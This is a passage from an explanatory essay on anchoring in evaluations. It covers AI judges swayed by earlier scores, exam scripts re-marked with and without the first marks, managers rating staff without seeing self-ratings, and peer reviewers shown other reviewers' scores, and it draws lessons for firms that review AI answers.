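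An AI judge can also create its own reference point. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for four qualities in a single response. Its scores for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and for consistency with the article's facts had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A summary can read smoothly and still get a date wrong, so GPT-4's first score probably influenced its second.

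The order of the scores also affected their accuracy, measured by agreement with experts. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.400 with the experts' when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last.

A firm can keep an AI judge from seeing its other scores by asking for each one in a separate request. In an exploratory test on student essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that separate requests halved the influence of a shared overall impression. The other half presumably comes from the essay itself, since good writing may lead a judge to score everything else more generously even when it can't see its earlier scores.

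## Examiners re-marking scripts with the first marks removed

Exam boards faced the problem of visible scores long before anyone reviewed AI answers. When a senior examiner checks an assistant's marking, or a candidate appeals against a result, someone marks the same script (the candidate's written answers) again, often with the first examiner's marks and comments still on the page. These reviewers are people who see scores from trained colleagues, whereas the AI judges in the Infobip experiments saw scores that researchers had made up.

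The best-known experiment is Murphy's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979). According to the abstract published by the English exam board AQA, two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of 200 scripts. Half of the copies carried the original marks and comments, and half had them removed. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by England's exams regulator Ofqual, reports that the new marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when the original marks were visible and 5.51 when they were removed. The correlation between old and new marks was 0.94 with the marks visible and 0.87 with them removed.

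Meadows and Billington (2005) point out in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* that the two senior examiners also agreed less with each other when the first marks were removed. Some of their agreement on the other scripts must have come from seeing the same first mark. A board that took that agreement as a sign of good marking would have been counting the first examiner's judgement three times, once in the original mark and once in each senior examiner's mark.

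Murphy used different scripts for the two halves of his study, so the scripts with the first marks removed may have been harder to mark. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) reports that Murphy considered this the only possible doubt about his conclusion.

### The same scripts with and without the marks

An experiment by Vidal Rodeiro (2007), which Ofqual cites, used 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each marked all 200 scripts, half with the original marks and comments removed and half with them visible. The half that one examiner saw with marks was the half that the other saw without them, so neither the choice of scripts nor a difference in strictness between the two examiners can explain the results.

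If a new mark differed from the original by more than a tenth of the marks available, the principal examiner, who is in charge of the paper, gave a third judgement. The original marks averaged 43.72 in Greek and 22.08 in English.

| Subject and condition | Average mark | Average difference from original | Identical to original | Needed a third judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek (60 marks), hidden | 43.93 | 1.97 | 17% | 2.5% |
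| Greek (60 marks), visible | 44.09 | 0.67 | 50% | 0% |
| English (40 marks), hidden | 25.31 | 5.64 | 2.5% | 51.5% |
| English (40 marks), visible | 22.73 | 1.84 | 35.5% | 11.5% |

Hiding the first marks increased the average difference between examiners' marks much more in English (by 3.8 marks out of 40) than in Greek (by 1.3 out of 60). The Greek examiners mostly checked for specified answers, while the English examiners had to judge how good a piece of writing was. In both subjects, though, the average difference was about three times as large when the first marks were hidden. The examiners may have relied on the first marks equally in both subjects, with a larger effect in English because they disagreed more there.

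Routine checks of examiners show a similar pattern. Meadows's *The Use of 'Live' Versus Photocopied Scripts in the First Phase Sample* compares two kinds of script that senior examiners used in June 2002 to decide whether assistants could start marking. Senior examiners re-marked "live" scripts with the assistant's marks still on them. For photocopied scripts, they compared the assistant's marks with marks set in advance. The discrepancies were 31 per cent larger for photocopies than for live scripts in science subjects, and 37 per cent larger in arts subjects, where they were already much bigger.

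Results varied widely among the arts subjects, however. Discrepancies were 80 per cent larger for photocopies in history but no larger in English literature. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the first marks, because assistants chose their own live scripts and the pre-set marks gave seniors less flexibility.

### How much weight the examiners gave the first mark

The English averages make it possible to estimate the weight on the prior score, on the assumption that the seniors blended the first mark with their own reading. Their blind average stands in for that reading:

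22.73 = (1 − w) × 25.31 + w × 22.08

w = (25.31 − 22.73) / (25.31 − 22.08) ≈ 0.8

These differences give a rough estimate of the weight examiners gave the first mark, which Vidal Rodeiro did not calculate. If examiners who see the first mark give it a weight of w, their differences from it should be (1 − w) times as large as when it is hidden. The average English difference shrank from 5.64 to 1.84, which implies a weight of about 0.67. The Greek differences imply almost exactly the same weight, although the Greek averages are too close together to give a separate estimate. Both weights are far above the 0.27 that GPT-4.1 gave a random prior score on one summary, but a colleague's real mark deserves more weight than a random number.

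A weight of 0.8 on the first mark would be best if the senior's typical error were twice the first examiner's. Exam boards assume nearly the opposite, since they put senior examiners in charge of correcting assistants. If the two were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5. But under the simple model, showing the first mark reduced accuracy only if the senior's typical error was less than about 82 per cent of the first examiner's.

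The blind marks don't show whether it was. The seniors' blind English marks were further from the originals than those of less senior assistants, whose marks differed from the originals by 4.49 on average. The seniors may have recognised merits that others missed or been too generous. The examiners had met to go over the mark scheme but had not completed the full standardisation that boards require before real marking. The seniors' blind marks also averaged 3.23 above the originals, so at least one set of marks was systematically too high or too low, which the simple model does not allow for.

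The English examiners marked more generously when the first marks were hidden. With a pass mark near the middle of the scale, more scripts would probably have passed when the senior examiners marked them blind, although nobody can say which of the extra passes would have been mistakes.

### Deference or useful information

The examiners may simply have deferred to the first marks. McVey, who found the same effect among university examiners in electronic engineering in 1975, thought that a second examiner tends to "lock" onto the first one's marks. According to Meadows and Billington, he was particularly worried that examiners did this without knowing who had given those marks or how experienced that person was. *The use of annotations in examination marking* (Crisp and Johnson, 2005) quotes Laming's more neutral explanation of Murphy's result, which is that the second examiner sees the first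 one's choice and takes it into account.

Alternatively, the first examiner's comments may have helped. A note in the margin might point out that an odd-looking paragraph is a clever imitation of the poem in the question, and a senior examiner who had missed this would be right to change the mark. Vidal Rodeiro accepts both readings, and adds that comments can also mislead. They draw attention to what the first examiner noticed, so a second examiner may be more likely to miss whatever the first one missed.

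Neither Murphy's experiment nor Vidal Rodeiro's can separate these explanations, because both removed the marks and comments together. If a senior examiner lowers a mark from 27 to 23, the data look the same whether a persuasive comment or the sight of the number 23 caused the change. Separating the two would still not show whether the lower mark was more accurate, because nobody knew what mark the script deserved.

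In 1984, Wilmut had examiners re-mark copies of scripts with the marks and comments removed, with only the marks removed, or with both left in place. Meadows and Billington report that he found no differences in the examiners' decisions, but they give no figures that would show whether the experiment was large enough to detect an effect. The result conflicts with Murphy's and doesn't separate the two explanations.

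Newton tested the effect of comments alone, using GCSE mathematics scripts from 1994. All the scripts had their marks removed, but some kept the first examiner's comments, ticks and crosses. Examiners agreed slightly more when they could see these, but the difference was not statistically significant. Meadows and Billington take this as a sign that marks influence examiners more than comments do. Mathematics is a poor subject for testing that idea, though, because examiners already agree so closely that comments can do little to increase agreement. Newton (1996) reports in *The reliability of marking of general certificate of secondary education scripts* that examiners marked mathematics extremely consistently and English notably less so.

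The distinction matters for review tools because a firm could hide an old score but keep the notes that came with it. The firm would have to limit those notes to specific faults that the reviewer can check, since a note like "three serious errors" reveals nearly as much as a low score.

### Whether the visible marks made the new ones more accurate

Vidal Rodeiro's figures allow a partial check on whether seeing the first marks helped seniors put scripts in the right order, because assistant examiners had also marked all the English scripts without seeing any earlier marks. If it helped, seniors who saw the first marks should agree better with the assistants than seniors who did not. They did, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.68. The correlation between the original marks and the assistants' marks was 0.70.

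The seniors may not have learned anything from the comments, since combining two imperfect marks usually cancels some of their errors. The published correlations and spreads imply that a weighted average of the original mark and the senior's blind mark, with a weight of 0.8 on the original, would have had a correlation of about 0.73 with the assistants' marks. Equal weights would have raised it to about 0.75. A board could therefore have hidden the first mark from the senior, averaged the two marks afterwards, and lost nothing by this measure.

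Fearnley directly tested averaging two examiners' marks, using 100 scripts from GCSE English and 100 from sixth-form business studies. Both conditions used the same scripts. In one, both examiners in a pair marked clean copies. In the other, the second examiner saw the first one's marks and comments. The benchmark was a senior examiner's mark on a clean copy. In both subjects, the average of two marks from clean copies was 0.6 of a mark closer to the benchmark than a single examiner's mark. When the second examiner had seen the first one's marks, the gain was 0.4 in English and zero in business studies.

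(These pairs were matched on their past performance. Random pairs working from clean copies gained slightly more, 0.8 in English and 0.7 in business studies.) Different examiners marked the clean copies and the copies with visible marks, so the visible marks may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. Still, if a second examiner copies part of the first one's error, averaging their marks cancels less of it.

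One of the senior examiners may also have been pulled toward the marks he could see. He re-marked English scripts that still showed the marks of two strict assistants, whose averages were 32.4 and 32.5. His own average was 33.6, while the senior who worked from clean copies averaged 35.1 and the assistants as a whole averaged over 36. With only one senior in each condition, the difference could also be because one was a stricter marker than the other.

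Fearnley also found that the "true" mark was open to dispute. Six reasonable definitions of it, such as a senior examiner's mark or the average of a whole panel, gave averages from 33.6 to 36.6 in English and from 22.8 to 28.2 out of 55 in business studies. The choice of definition could determine whether an examiner seemed accurate or badly wrong.

### A test on real appeals

Ofqual came closest to measuring whether hiding marks reduces errors. Critics of the appeals system in England had complained that examiners approved the original mark without properly checking it because they could see it. Ofqual asked 32 senior examiners to re-mark 280 scripts, drawn from three exams, whose marks had already been appealed. The examiners first did an ordinary review, in which they saw the original marks and were supposed to change only those that could not be justified. They later marked clean copies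 alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and agreed on a joint mark. Ofqual treated the average of all the marks that examiners working alone gave a script's clean copies as its true score.

The original mark was within two marks of the true score for 74 per cent of scripts. This rose to 86 per cent when two examiners marked clean copies and settled their differences. The ordinary review came second, with 5 or 6 percentage points fewer scripts within that range. A single examiner with a clean copy was less accurate than the ordinary review overall, and the least accurate of all the methods on the exam with mostly long answers. Hiding the marks therefore reduced accuracy when it meant replacing two readings with one, particularly on the long-answer exam, which required the most judgement.

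The true score may have been biased in favour of either type of review. Each clean mark was part of the average it was compared with, so the clean marks looked slightly more accurate than they were. But the examiners had already seen some of the same scripts with the original marks on them. If they remembered any of those marks, the true score would have been too close to the originals, making the ordinary review look more accurate than it was.

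The comparison also put the single clean mark at an unnecessary disadvantage, because it replaced the original mark and everything the first examiner had noticed was lost. Ofqual did not report how accurate the average of the original mark and a new clean mark would have been, though averaging them is the cheapest way to keep both readings independent.

The examiners did not all understand the ordinary review the same way. In a survey of 31 of them, 12 agreed that they marked everything afresh and gave the candidate the new mark, while 12 disagreed. Deciding whether someone else's mark is defensible is a different task from deciding what mark a script deserves. A reviewer asked whether an old score of 80 seems reasonable may let it stand even if they would have given 68.

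Examiners were also more willing to lower marks when no candidate would suffer. On one of the exams, they lowered the marks of 37.6 per cent of scripts in the study's ordinary review, compared with 23.3 per cent of the same scripts in the real appeals. Hiding the first marks would not have removed this leniency, because an examiner handling an appeal knows that the candidate was disappointed. A reviewer who knows that an AI answer has already failed once may be similarly lenient, even though no candidate would suffer.

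### The cost of settling disagreements

Removing the marks did not slow the re-marking. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners re-marked five or six scripts an hour with or without them, although some had expected scripts with visible marks to be quicker. The extra work came afterwards, in settling disputes. In Greek, the principal examiner settled about five disputed scripts an hour. At that rate, the 103 disputes in English with hidden marks would take about 21 hours, and the 23 with visible marks less than 5. The 200 scripts took roughly 36 hours to re-mark, so hiding the marks would have increased the total work by about 40 per cent.

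The disputes came from existing disagreements that hiding the marks exposed. If two examiners would independently give a script 20 and 27, but the second sees the 20 and writes 21, their disagreement stays hidden. An earlier pilot had the same effect. In 2004 the Welsh exam board WJEC stopped senior examiners from seeing assistants' marks in a computing exam until they had finished their own marking. Meadows and Billington report that seniors and assistants then differed more than in previous years, even though the paper was straightforward and the mark scheme fairly objective.

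Discussion also adds time: the pairs in Ofqual's study took about six minutes per script to agree on a mark, after marking it twice. They considered this the fairest and most accurate method but also the hardest to fit into the appeals timetable. Fourteen of the 31 examiners chose the existing review as the best system for the future, slightly more than chose two clean marks with discussion. Nobody chose a single clean mark. One examiner said that seeing the original mark made them confident they had not missed anything.

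Ofqual tested a cheaper rule that ignores small disagreements, keeping the original mark unless the reviewer's mark differed by more than two or three marks. This left between 72.5 and 95 per cent of marks unchanged, depending on the exam and the limit. But the results were less accurate than those of the ordinary review because small corrections were often right, and the wider limit reduced accuracy more.

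A firm that only approves or rejects answers can limit third opinions to cases where two reviewers' scores fall on opposite sides of the pass threshold. If the threshold is 65 and the reviewers give a refund answer 70 and 85, the answer passes either way, and nobody needs to settle the 15-point difference. Scores of 62 and 68 are closer together, but they need a third opinion because they lead to opposite decisions.

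## Managers rating staff without seeing the self-ratings

In a yearly staff appraisal, the first score a manager sees often comes from the employee, whose bonus may depend on the result, whereas the first mark on an exam script comes from a trained examiner with no stake in it. Companies collect these self-ratings partly because employees tend to find an appraisal fairer when they have a say in it. An AI system that reports 95 per cent confidence in its own answer gives the reviewer a similar self-rating as a reference point.

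In laboratory experiments by Klimoski and Inks (1990) and Shore, Adams and Tashchian (1998), people who saw another participant's high self-rating judged that participant's work more favourably than people who saw no self-rating, and those who saw a low one judged it less favourably. A manager who has worked with someone for a year may be harder to sway. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted*, studied a company whose managers rated their staff for one year without seeing the self-ratings.

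### The missing self-ratings of 2016

The company is a financial services firm with offices in more than 20 countries. Every October its employees rate their own work from 1 to 5. From 2015 to 2018, managers normally saw these self-ratings before giving their own ratings in November, which fed into bonuses and promotions. In 2016 managers had to give their ratings before seeing the self-ratings. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this unintended change to a shortage of time unrelated to the appraisals, while a Harvard Kennedy School summary describes a software glitch.

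The cause matters because a deliberate change could have misled the researchers. If the company had hidden self-ratings only from managers it thought too generous, for example, any difference might have come from those managers. An unexpected accident that affects everyone is closer to random assignment, so Bohnet and colleagues compared 2016 with the three ordinary years. The workforce had hardly changed (women received 38.6 per cent of ratings in ordinary years and 37.6 per cent in 2016), and employees rated themselves as highly as before.

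| | Self-ratings visible (2015, 2017, 2018) | Self-ratings hidden (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 38,022 | 11,664 |
| Average self-rating | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Average manager rating | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Correlation of manager rating with self-rating | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of manager rating with previous year's manager rating | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Managers gave slightly lower ratings in 2016, and their ratings followed the self-ratings less closely. Both differences are statistically significant, but something else about 2016 could have caused them. For example, the average would also have fallen if head office had asked for stricter ratings that year. Having nearly 50,000 ratings does little to rule this out, because such a request could have affected all the managers. A steady trend is an unlikely explanation, because there were ordinary years both before and after 2016.

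### A small weight on the self-rating

The averages give a rough weight for the self-rating, by the same method as for the English examiners. The 2016 average stands in for the managers' own reading:

w = (3.22 − 3.19) / (3.52 − 3.19) ≈ 0.09

Bohnet and colleagues did not calculate this weight. It is far below the 0.8 that the examiners seem to have given a colleague's mark, but it may be too low, because the company told managers roughly what share of staff should get each rating: 5 per cent a 5, 25 per cent a 4, 45 per cent a 3, 20 per cent a 2 and 5 per cent a 1. A manager who keeps to these targets can give a boastful employee a 4 that would otherwise have gone to a modest one without changing the average.

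Another estimate avoids most of that problem by looking at who got the higher ratings. Among employees with the same rating the year before, and after adjusting for differences between managers, each extra point in the self-rating went with an extra 0.41 in the manager's rating in ordinary years. In 2016 it went with an extra 0.35, although the managers couldn't see it. If managers in ordinary years blended their own reading with the self-rating, then:

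0.35 × (1 − w) + w = 0.41

This also gives a weight of about 0.09.

Most of the link between the two ratings therefore remained when managers could not see the self-ratings. Employees and managers know about the same missed deadlines and successful projects, so they should agree to some extent. Copying by managers explains only the smaller part of the 0.46 correlation from ordinary years, which someone who had only that figure could not have known.

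### Falling back on last year's rating

As managers' ratings moved away from the self-ratings, they moved closer to the employees' ratings from the year before. Among employees with the same self-rating, each extra point in the previous year's rating was associated with an extra 0.23 points in the manager's rating in ordinary years and 0.30 in 2016. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that managers who lacked one reference point relied more on another.

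Some of that increase could have happened even if no manager looked at an old rating. A manager with a settled opinion of an employee will give similar ratings every year, and that opinion counts for more when there is no self-rating to consider. But a weight of 0.09 on the self-rating would explain only a rise from about 0.27 (0.91 × 0.30) to 0.30. The actual rise started from 0.23, which suggests that managers relied more on past ratings in 2016.

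Managers may have looked up the old ratings or remembered them. Bohnet and colleagues have no record of which managers consulted the old ratings. Bohnet told Harvard Gazette, in *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, that managers must have gone back to the previous year's self-evaluations, but the paper's analysis uses the managers' own earlier ratings. Managers had seen the self-ratings before giving their 2015 ratings, so an employee who boasted in 2015 could still have benefited a little in 2016.

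### Why the gender and race gaps remained

Bohnet and colleagues had expected hiding self-ratings to help women, who rated themselves lower than men did. The table shows the averages for employees who disclosed their race. "Of colour" covers everyone who chose a category other than White.

| Group | Self-rating, ordinary years | Manager rating, self-rating visible | Manager rating, self-rating hidden |
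|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 3.59 | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| White women | 3.52 | 3.30 | 3.26 |
| Men of colour | 3.57 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Women of colour | 3.42 | 3.17 | 3.16 |

The pattern barely changed. Bohnet and colleagues give two reasons why women saw no improvement. First, managers already made up for most of women's modesty in ordinary years. Across the whole company, women rated themselves 0.14 of a point below men, but managers rated them only 0.04 below. Second, the researchers think the previous year's ratings carried the old pattern into 2016.

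The second reason may be right, but the figures can be explained without it. Self-ratings had a weight of 0.09 in managers' ratings, so women's lower self-ratings could have widened the gender gap in those ratings by only about 0.01 of a point. Hiding the self-ratings could not have narrowed the gap by more than that, even if managers hadn't seen any old ratings either. The study's margin of error for a change in the gap was roughly 0.035, so an improvement that small would not have shown up. The closer link with last year's ratings is much better evidence than the unchanged gaps that managers used old ratings in place of self-ratings.

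The race gap came mostly from the managers. In the United States, where the company had nearly complete data on race, managers gave Black employees an average of 2.99 and White employees 3.29 when they could see the self-ratings. In 2016, when they couldn't, the averages were 2.96 and 3.26, so the gap was still 0.30. Black employees also rated themselves lower than White employees did, but the gap was smaller (3.41 compared with 3.61). Hiding a reference point can't remove a difference that arises in the reviewer's own judgment, whether that difference reflects prejudice, unequal opportunities or the quality of the work.

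Every group also rated itself higher than its managers did. Even the self-ratings of women of colour, which were the lowest of the four groups, would have pulled managers' ratings up. Hiding self-ratings could therefore help women of colour only relative to their colleagues, whose ratings would fall more. That still matters when a company limits the number of top ratings.

### Employees with no rating history

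Bohnet and colleagues also looked at employees in their first year at the company, who had no earlier ratings for managers to use. These employees received 7,162 ratings in the ordinary years and 2,121 in 2016. Without the self-ratings, their average rating fell by 0.12 points for men and 0.05 for women, compared with about 0.03 for staff as a whole. That fits the idea that managers depend more on self-ratings when they have little other information. But managers also rated newcomers lower than other staff, so newcomers' self-ratings may have been further above their managers' opinions. In that case, newcomers' average would fall further even if managers gave their self-ratings no more weight than those of other staff.

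The result for women of colour drew the most attention. Their average rose from 2.79 to 2.83, while the other three groups' averages fell by 0.06 to 0.13. This put them above White men (2.79) and men of colour (2.70), but below White women (2.86).

These figures come from few people. The company knew the race of 1,532 of the newcomers it rated in 2016, but the paper does not report how many were women of colour. If their share was the same as in the whole workforce, about one in six, there were around 250. The direct test of whether their position changed in 2016 gave a p-value of 0.14, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The race gap in 2016 was significantly smaller for women than for men only when the researchers compared newcomers under the same manager, which left 787 ratings.

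Bohnet and colleagues call the finding suggestive, but Harvard Kennedy School omits that caution in its summary and reports that these women "fared notably better". Managers may also have other reference points for newcomers, such as the job interview or the salary the employee negotiated.

### Whether the ratings became more accurate

The company had no objective measure of performance, so nobody can say whether the 2016 ratings were more accurate. The lower average was closer to the 3.05 that the company's targets imply, but those targets only limit how many employees get each rating and don't establish what anyone deserved. Self-ratings may also contain information that a manager needs. An employee who spent March rescuing a colleague's project might mention it in October, when the manager has forgotten.

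A laboratory experiment with known scores comes closer to testing accuracy. Klement's *Women are their own enemies* describes an experiment by Megalokonomou and colleagues (2026) in which 350 people answered 20 questions on science and mathematics and guessed their own scores. Another 1,750 people, acting as advisers, saw the guesses and recommended either a more or a less ambitious next task. Men got 11 questions right on average and women 10, but men guessed higher than women at every level of performance. The advisers recommended the more ambitious task for 44 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women. When they also saw the real scores, they recommended it for 47 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women.

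Other advisers were warned that men tend to overstate their performance and women to understate it. They recommended the ambitious task for 37 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, although the men had done slightly better on the quiz. The warning seems to have made them overcorrect. All the groups Klement describes saw the self-estimates, so the experiment doesn't show what hiding them would have done.

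### Reference points left on the screen

If reviewers replace a hidden reference point with another, hiding one can make a verdict worse even when the hidden one was misleading. Suppose a revised refund answer deserves 68, and the reviewer's own reading is also 68. The screen shows the AI's confidence of 90 and the old version's score of 40, and the reviewer gives each a weight of 0.1:

0.8 × 68 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 67.4

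The answer passes the threshold of 65. The firm then hides the AI's confidence because it is often too high. If the weight on the old score stayed at 0.1, the answer would still pass with 65.2. But if the reviewer now gives the old score a weight of 0.2, the answer gets 62.4 and fails. The firm might conclude that reviewers had stopped trusting an overconfident AI, when the extra weight on the old score had caused the wrongful rejection.

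Before testing a change like this, the firm needs to list everything its reviewers can still compare the answer with. The list might include the number of attempts, a colleague's comments, the word "revised", the verdicts on similar answers and whatever reviewers remember. Some reference points are easy to miss. For example, Latham, Whyte and colleagues (2008) studied how managers' own latest appraisals can affect the ratings they later give others.

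The firm could then compare four groups of reviewers: those who see both the AI's confidence and the old score, those who see only the confidence, those who see only the old score, and those who see neither. Each group would need to review some answers with high old scores and some with low ones. If the old score moves verdicts more among reviewers who see only that score than among those who see both figures, reviewers are substituting it for the AI's confidence. The review software could also record who opens an answer's history, which would settle the question that Bohnet and colleagues had to leave open.

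The company in the study has since stopped sharing self-ratings with managers, Bohnet told the Harvard Gazette. Employees can still write them and discuss them after managers have decided, she said, which is a form of delayed reveal. Managers will still know last year's rating, though, because they usually gave it themselves. A firm reviewing AI answers can send each revised answer to a reviewer who has never seen the earlier version, which is harder to do in staff appraisal.

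## Peer reviewers and earlier scores or decisions

At computer science conferences, authors often reply to the first reviews, and reviewers may then change their scores. Reviewers seldom do so. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, only 9.8 per cent of reviews had their scores changed. Reviewers may have stuck to their first scores, or the authors' replies may have been weak. Many reviewers may also not have engaged, since only about a third of reviews came from a reviewer who joined the discussion afterwards.

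A reviewer's possible reference points include their own first score, other reviewers' scores, and the news that another conference rejected the paper. Researchers have run separate experiments on each.

### The reviewer's own first score

In a real conference, a low score that stays low after the authors reply is weak evidence of anchoring, because the reviewer may have found the reply unconvincing or may be penalising the authors for a mistake. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, removed both explanations in a randomised trial with 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science. They wrote a fake paper with a fault that nobody could blame on its authors.

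Half of the participants read the paper with a working animated graph, in which the proposed method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23. All participants believed the study was about animated figures, and the review form asked for comments on any they had seen. When people in the second group said they had seen none, the experimenter acted puzzled, secretly switched the web page to the working version and asked them to reload it. They could then change any part of their review.

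| | Overall score (1 to 10) | Score for the evidence (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen graph, first review | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Same reviewers after the correction | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Control group, working graph from the start | 6.04 | 2.35 |

If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores would have stayed below the control group's. Liu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided permutation test, which shuffles people between the groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. They found no significant difference in either the overall score or the evidence score (p = 0.61 for both). Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen control score had a 50 per cent chance of being higher than a randomly chosen revised score for the overall score, and a 49 per cent chance for the evidence score.

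The trial was too small to settle the matter for the overall score. According to the preprint, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), the researchers had planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they expected. With the actual spread, the usual formula gives about 0.7 points as the smallest difference they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. Even the expected spread would have given about 0.6, so the plan was optimistic from the start. The frozen graph had lowered the first overall scores by only 0.52 points, so the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the difference even if nobody had revised anything. The first scores did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.058).

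The reviewers closed 0.39 points of the 0.52-point gap, which under the weighting model implies a weight of 0.25 on their own first score. The margin of error is so wide that the true weight could be anywhere from zero to one.

The evidence score is more informative because the graph affected it more. Before the correction, a control reviewer had a 64 per cent chance of giving the higher evidence score. Afterwards the estimate was 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 to 59. That range is consistent with some anchoring, but reviewers clearly did not just keep their first evidence scores.

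A conference or firm that sees few revisions can't conclude that its reviewers are anchored unless it knows how many revisions the new information justified. Of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen graph, 39 kept their overall score, but the 54 needed to add only 28 points in total to match the control group's average, and they added 21.

The 13 reviewers who had little confidence in their own reviews gave an average revised score of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for low-confidence reviewers in the control group. Confident reviewers in the two groups gave the same average revised score. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that unsure reviewers stay close to their first score, perhaps because they can't tell how much the new result matters. Some participants said they had no context for judging the result, and they remained unsure about it after the correction.

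The trial is mildly encouraging for delayed reveal, where the reviewer's own first score becomes a reference point. But the staged error gave reviewers an easy excuse to change their minds, since no one could have seen a graph that failed to load, whereas a refund reviewer who overlooked a wrong date has to admit a mistake before changing the score. The participants also had no other reviewers watching them and had written their first review only minutes earlier.

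### Scores from other reviewers

Medical researchers who review grant proposals sometimes see one another's scores before finalizing their own. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in two real grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal, then saw an invented range of scores, such as "2–5", presented as coming from other reviewers, and could revise their own score. The evaluators were anonymous to one another, so they didn't have to worry about offending a colleague.

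In the first competition, where scores ran from 1 to 8, the invented scores were always somewhat higher or lower than the evaluator's own. In the second, where scores ran from 1 to 9, evaluators saw "1–3", "4–6" or "7–9" regardless of the score they had given. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores. The revisions in the other groups were therefore a response to the displayed scores, not second thoughts that people would have had anyway.

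*Social Influence among Experts*, an earlier paper by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues on the first competition, reports that reviewers revised their scores 47 per cent of the time. Across both competitions, Lane and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of revisions went towards the displayed scores. Compared with reviewers whose own score fell inside the displayed range, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

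If the displayed scores differed from the evaluators' own by about three points on average, the evaluators gave lower scores a weight of roughly 0.25 and higher scores a weight of roughly 0.15. A score from one equally accurate and independent colleague would deserve a weight of 0.5, and scores from several colleagues would together deserve more. If the displayed scores had been real, the evaluators would probably have relied on them too little.

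### Why low scores may count for more

Much of the difference between 0.76 and 0.45 comes from proposals with very high or very low first scores. Evaluators who had given a top score could see only lower ones, and those who had given a bottom score could see only higher ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that in the first competition, reviewers lowered very good scores 64 per cent of the time but raised very bad ones only 24 per cent.

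Evaluators with middling first scores could be shown either lower or higher scores, so they allow a fairer comparison. They lowered their own scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the exact first score widened the gap to 0.66 against 0.50, which could still be due to chance. In the second competition, the low range was also further from many of these evaluators' first scores. A first score of 6 was three points from the top of "1–3" but only one point from the bottom of "7–9", and nearly twice as many evaluators had given a 6 as a 4.

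So the evidence that a low score moves reviewers more than an equally distant high one is weaker than the headline figures suggest. There is better evidence that reviewers tend to keep the very bad scores they give, and they may have good reason to. A reviewer who gives a proposal the lowest score has usually found a serious fault, which is still there even if others liked the proposal. But when a reviewer has given a top score, a colleague's low score is a reason to think they missed a fault.

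Comments from the second competition fit this explanation. When evaluators saw lower scores, 85 per cent of their comments were about the proposal's merits and methods, compared with 74 per cent when they saw higher scores and 62 per cent when the scores matched their own. One evaluator gave a proposal a 5, saw "1–3", and lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not controlled for a major influence on gut bacteria. That flaw may have been real, even though the evaluator looked for it because of invented scores. The evaluator may also have lowered the score first and then looked for a justification.

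The same imbalance appeared in DeepSeek's refund decisions. In a firm, it would make approvals rarer when reviewers can see one another's scores. For example, if two reviewers give a refund answer 72 and 58, their average is 65 and the answer passes. If they see each other's scores, and the higher scorer moves 25 per cent of the way towards the other's score while the lower scorer moves 15 per cent, their scores become 68.5 and 60.1. The average falls to 64.3 and the answer fails. Sharing scores would therefore prevent some false approvals but increase wrongful rejections.

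### More agreement and different winners

Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 evaluations in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Evaluators lowered 25 per cent of these scores, raised 9 per cent and left the rest unchanged. The scores became more alike, with the average standard deviation falling from 2.18 to 1.92 in the first competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the second.

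The order of the proposals changed too. Judged by these evaluations alone, four of the top ten proposals in the first competition would have lost their place after the revisions, as would two of the top five in the second. Nobody followed the projects to see which ones succeeded, so it is impossible to tell whether the new winners were better. (In the first competition, the organisers awarded the money on the initial scores, so the invented ones did no harm.)

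Seeing other people's scores also changes how much each reviewer's opinion counts. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that very highly cited reviewers revised 24 per cent less often than others, and that women revised 13 per cent more often than men. The average moves towards the scores of reviewers who revise less, whether or not those reviewers are more accurate. A firm that collects all the scores before revealing any can still take an average in which everyone counts equally.

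Liu and colleagues mention a large randomised trial at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, that looked for herding in reviewers' discussions and found no evidence of it. Unlike the grant evaluators, who saw only numbers, those reviewers could exchange arguments.

### A paper that another conference rejected

Authors usually submit a rejected paper to the next conference, and some organisers want reviewers to know about the earlier rejection. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how knowing this affects a reviewer's verdict. They recruited master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates, mainly from five leading American universities. As an incentive, they offered anyone who wrote a good review a place among ICML's reviewers. Each participant had several weeks to review one of 19 unpublished papers.

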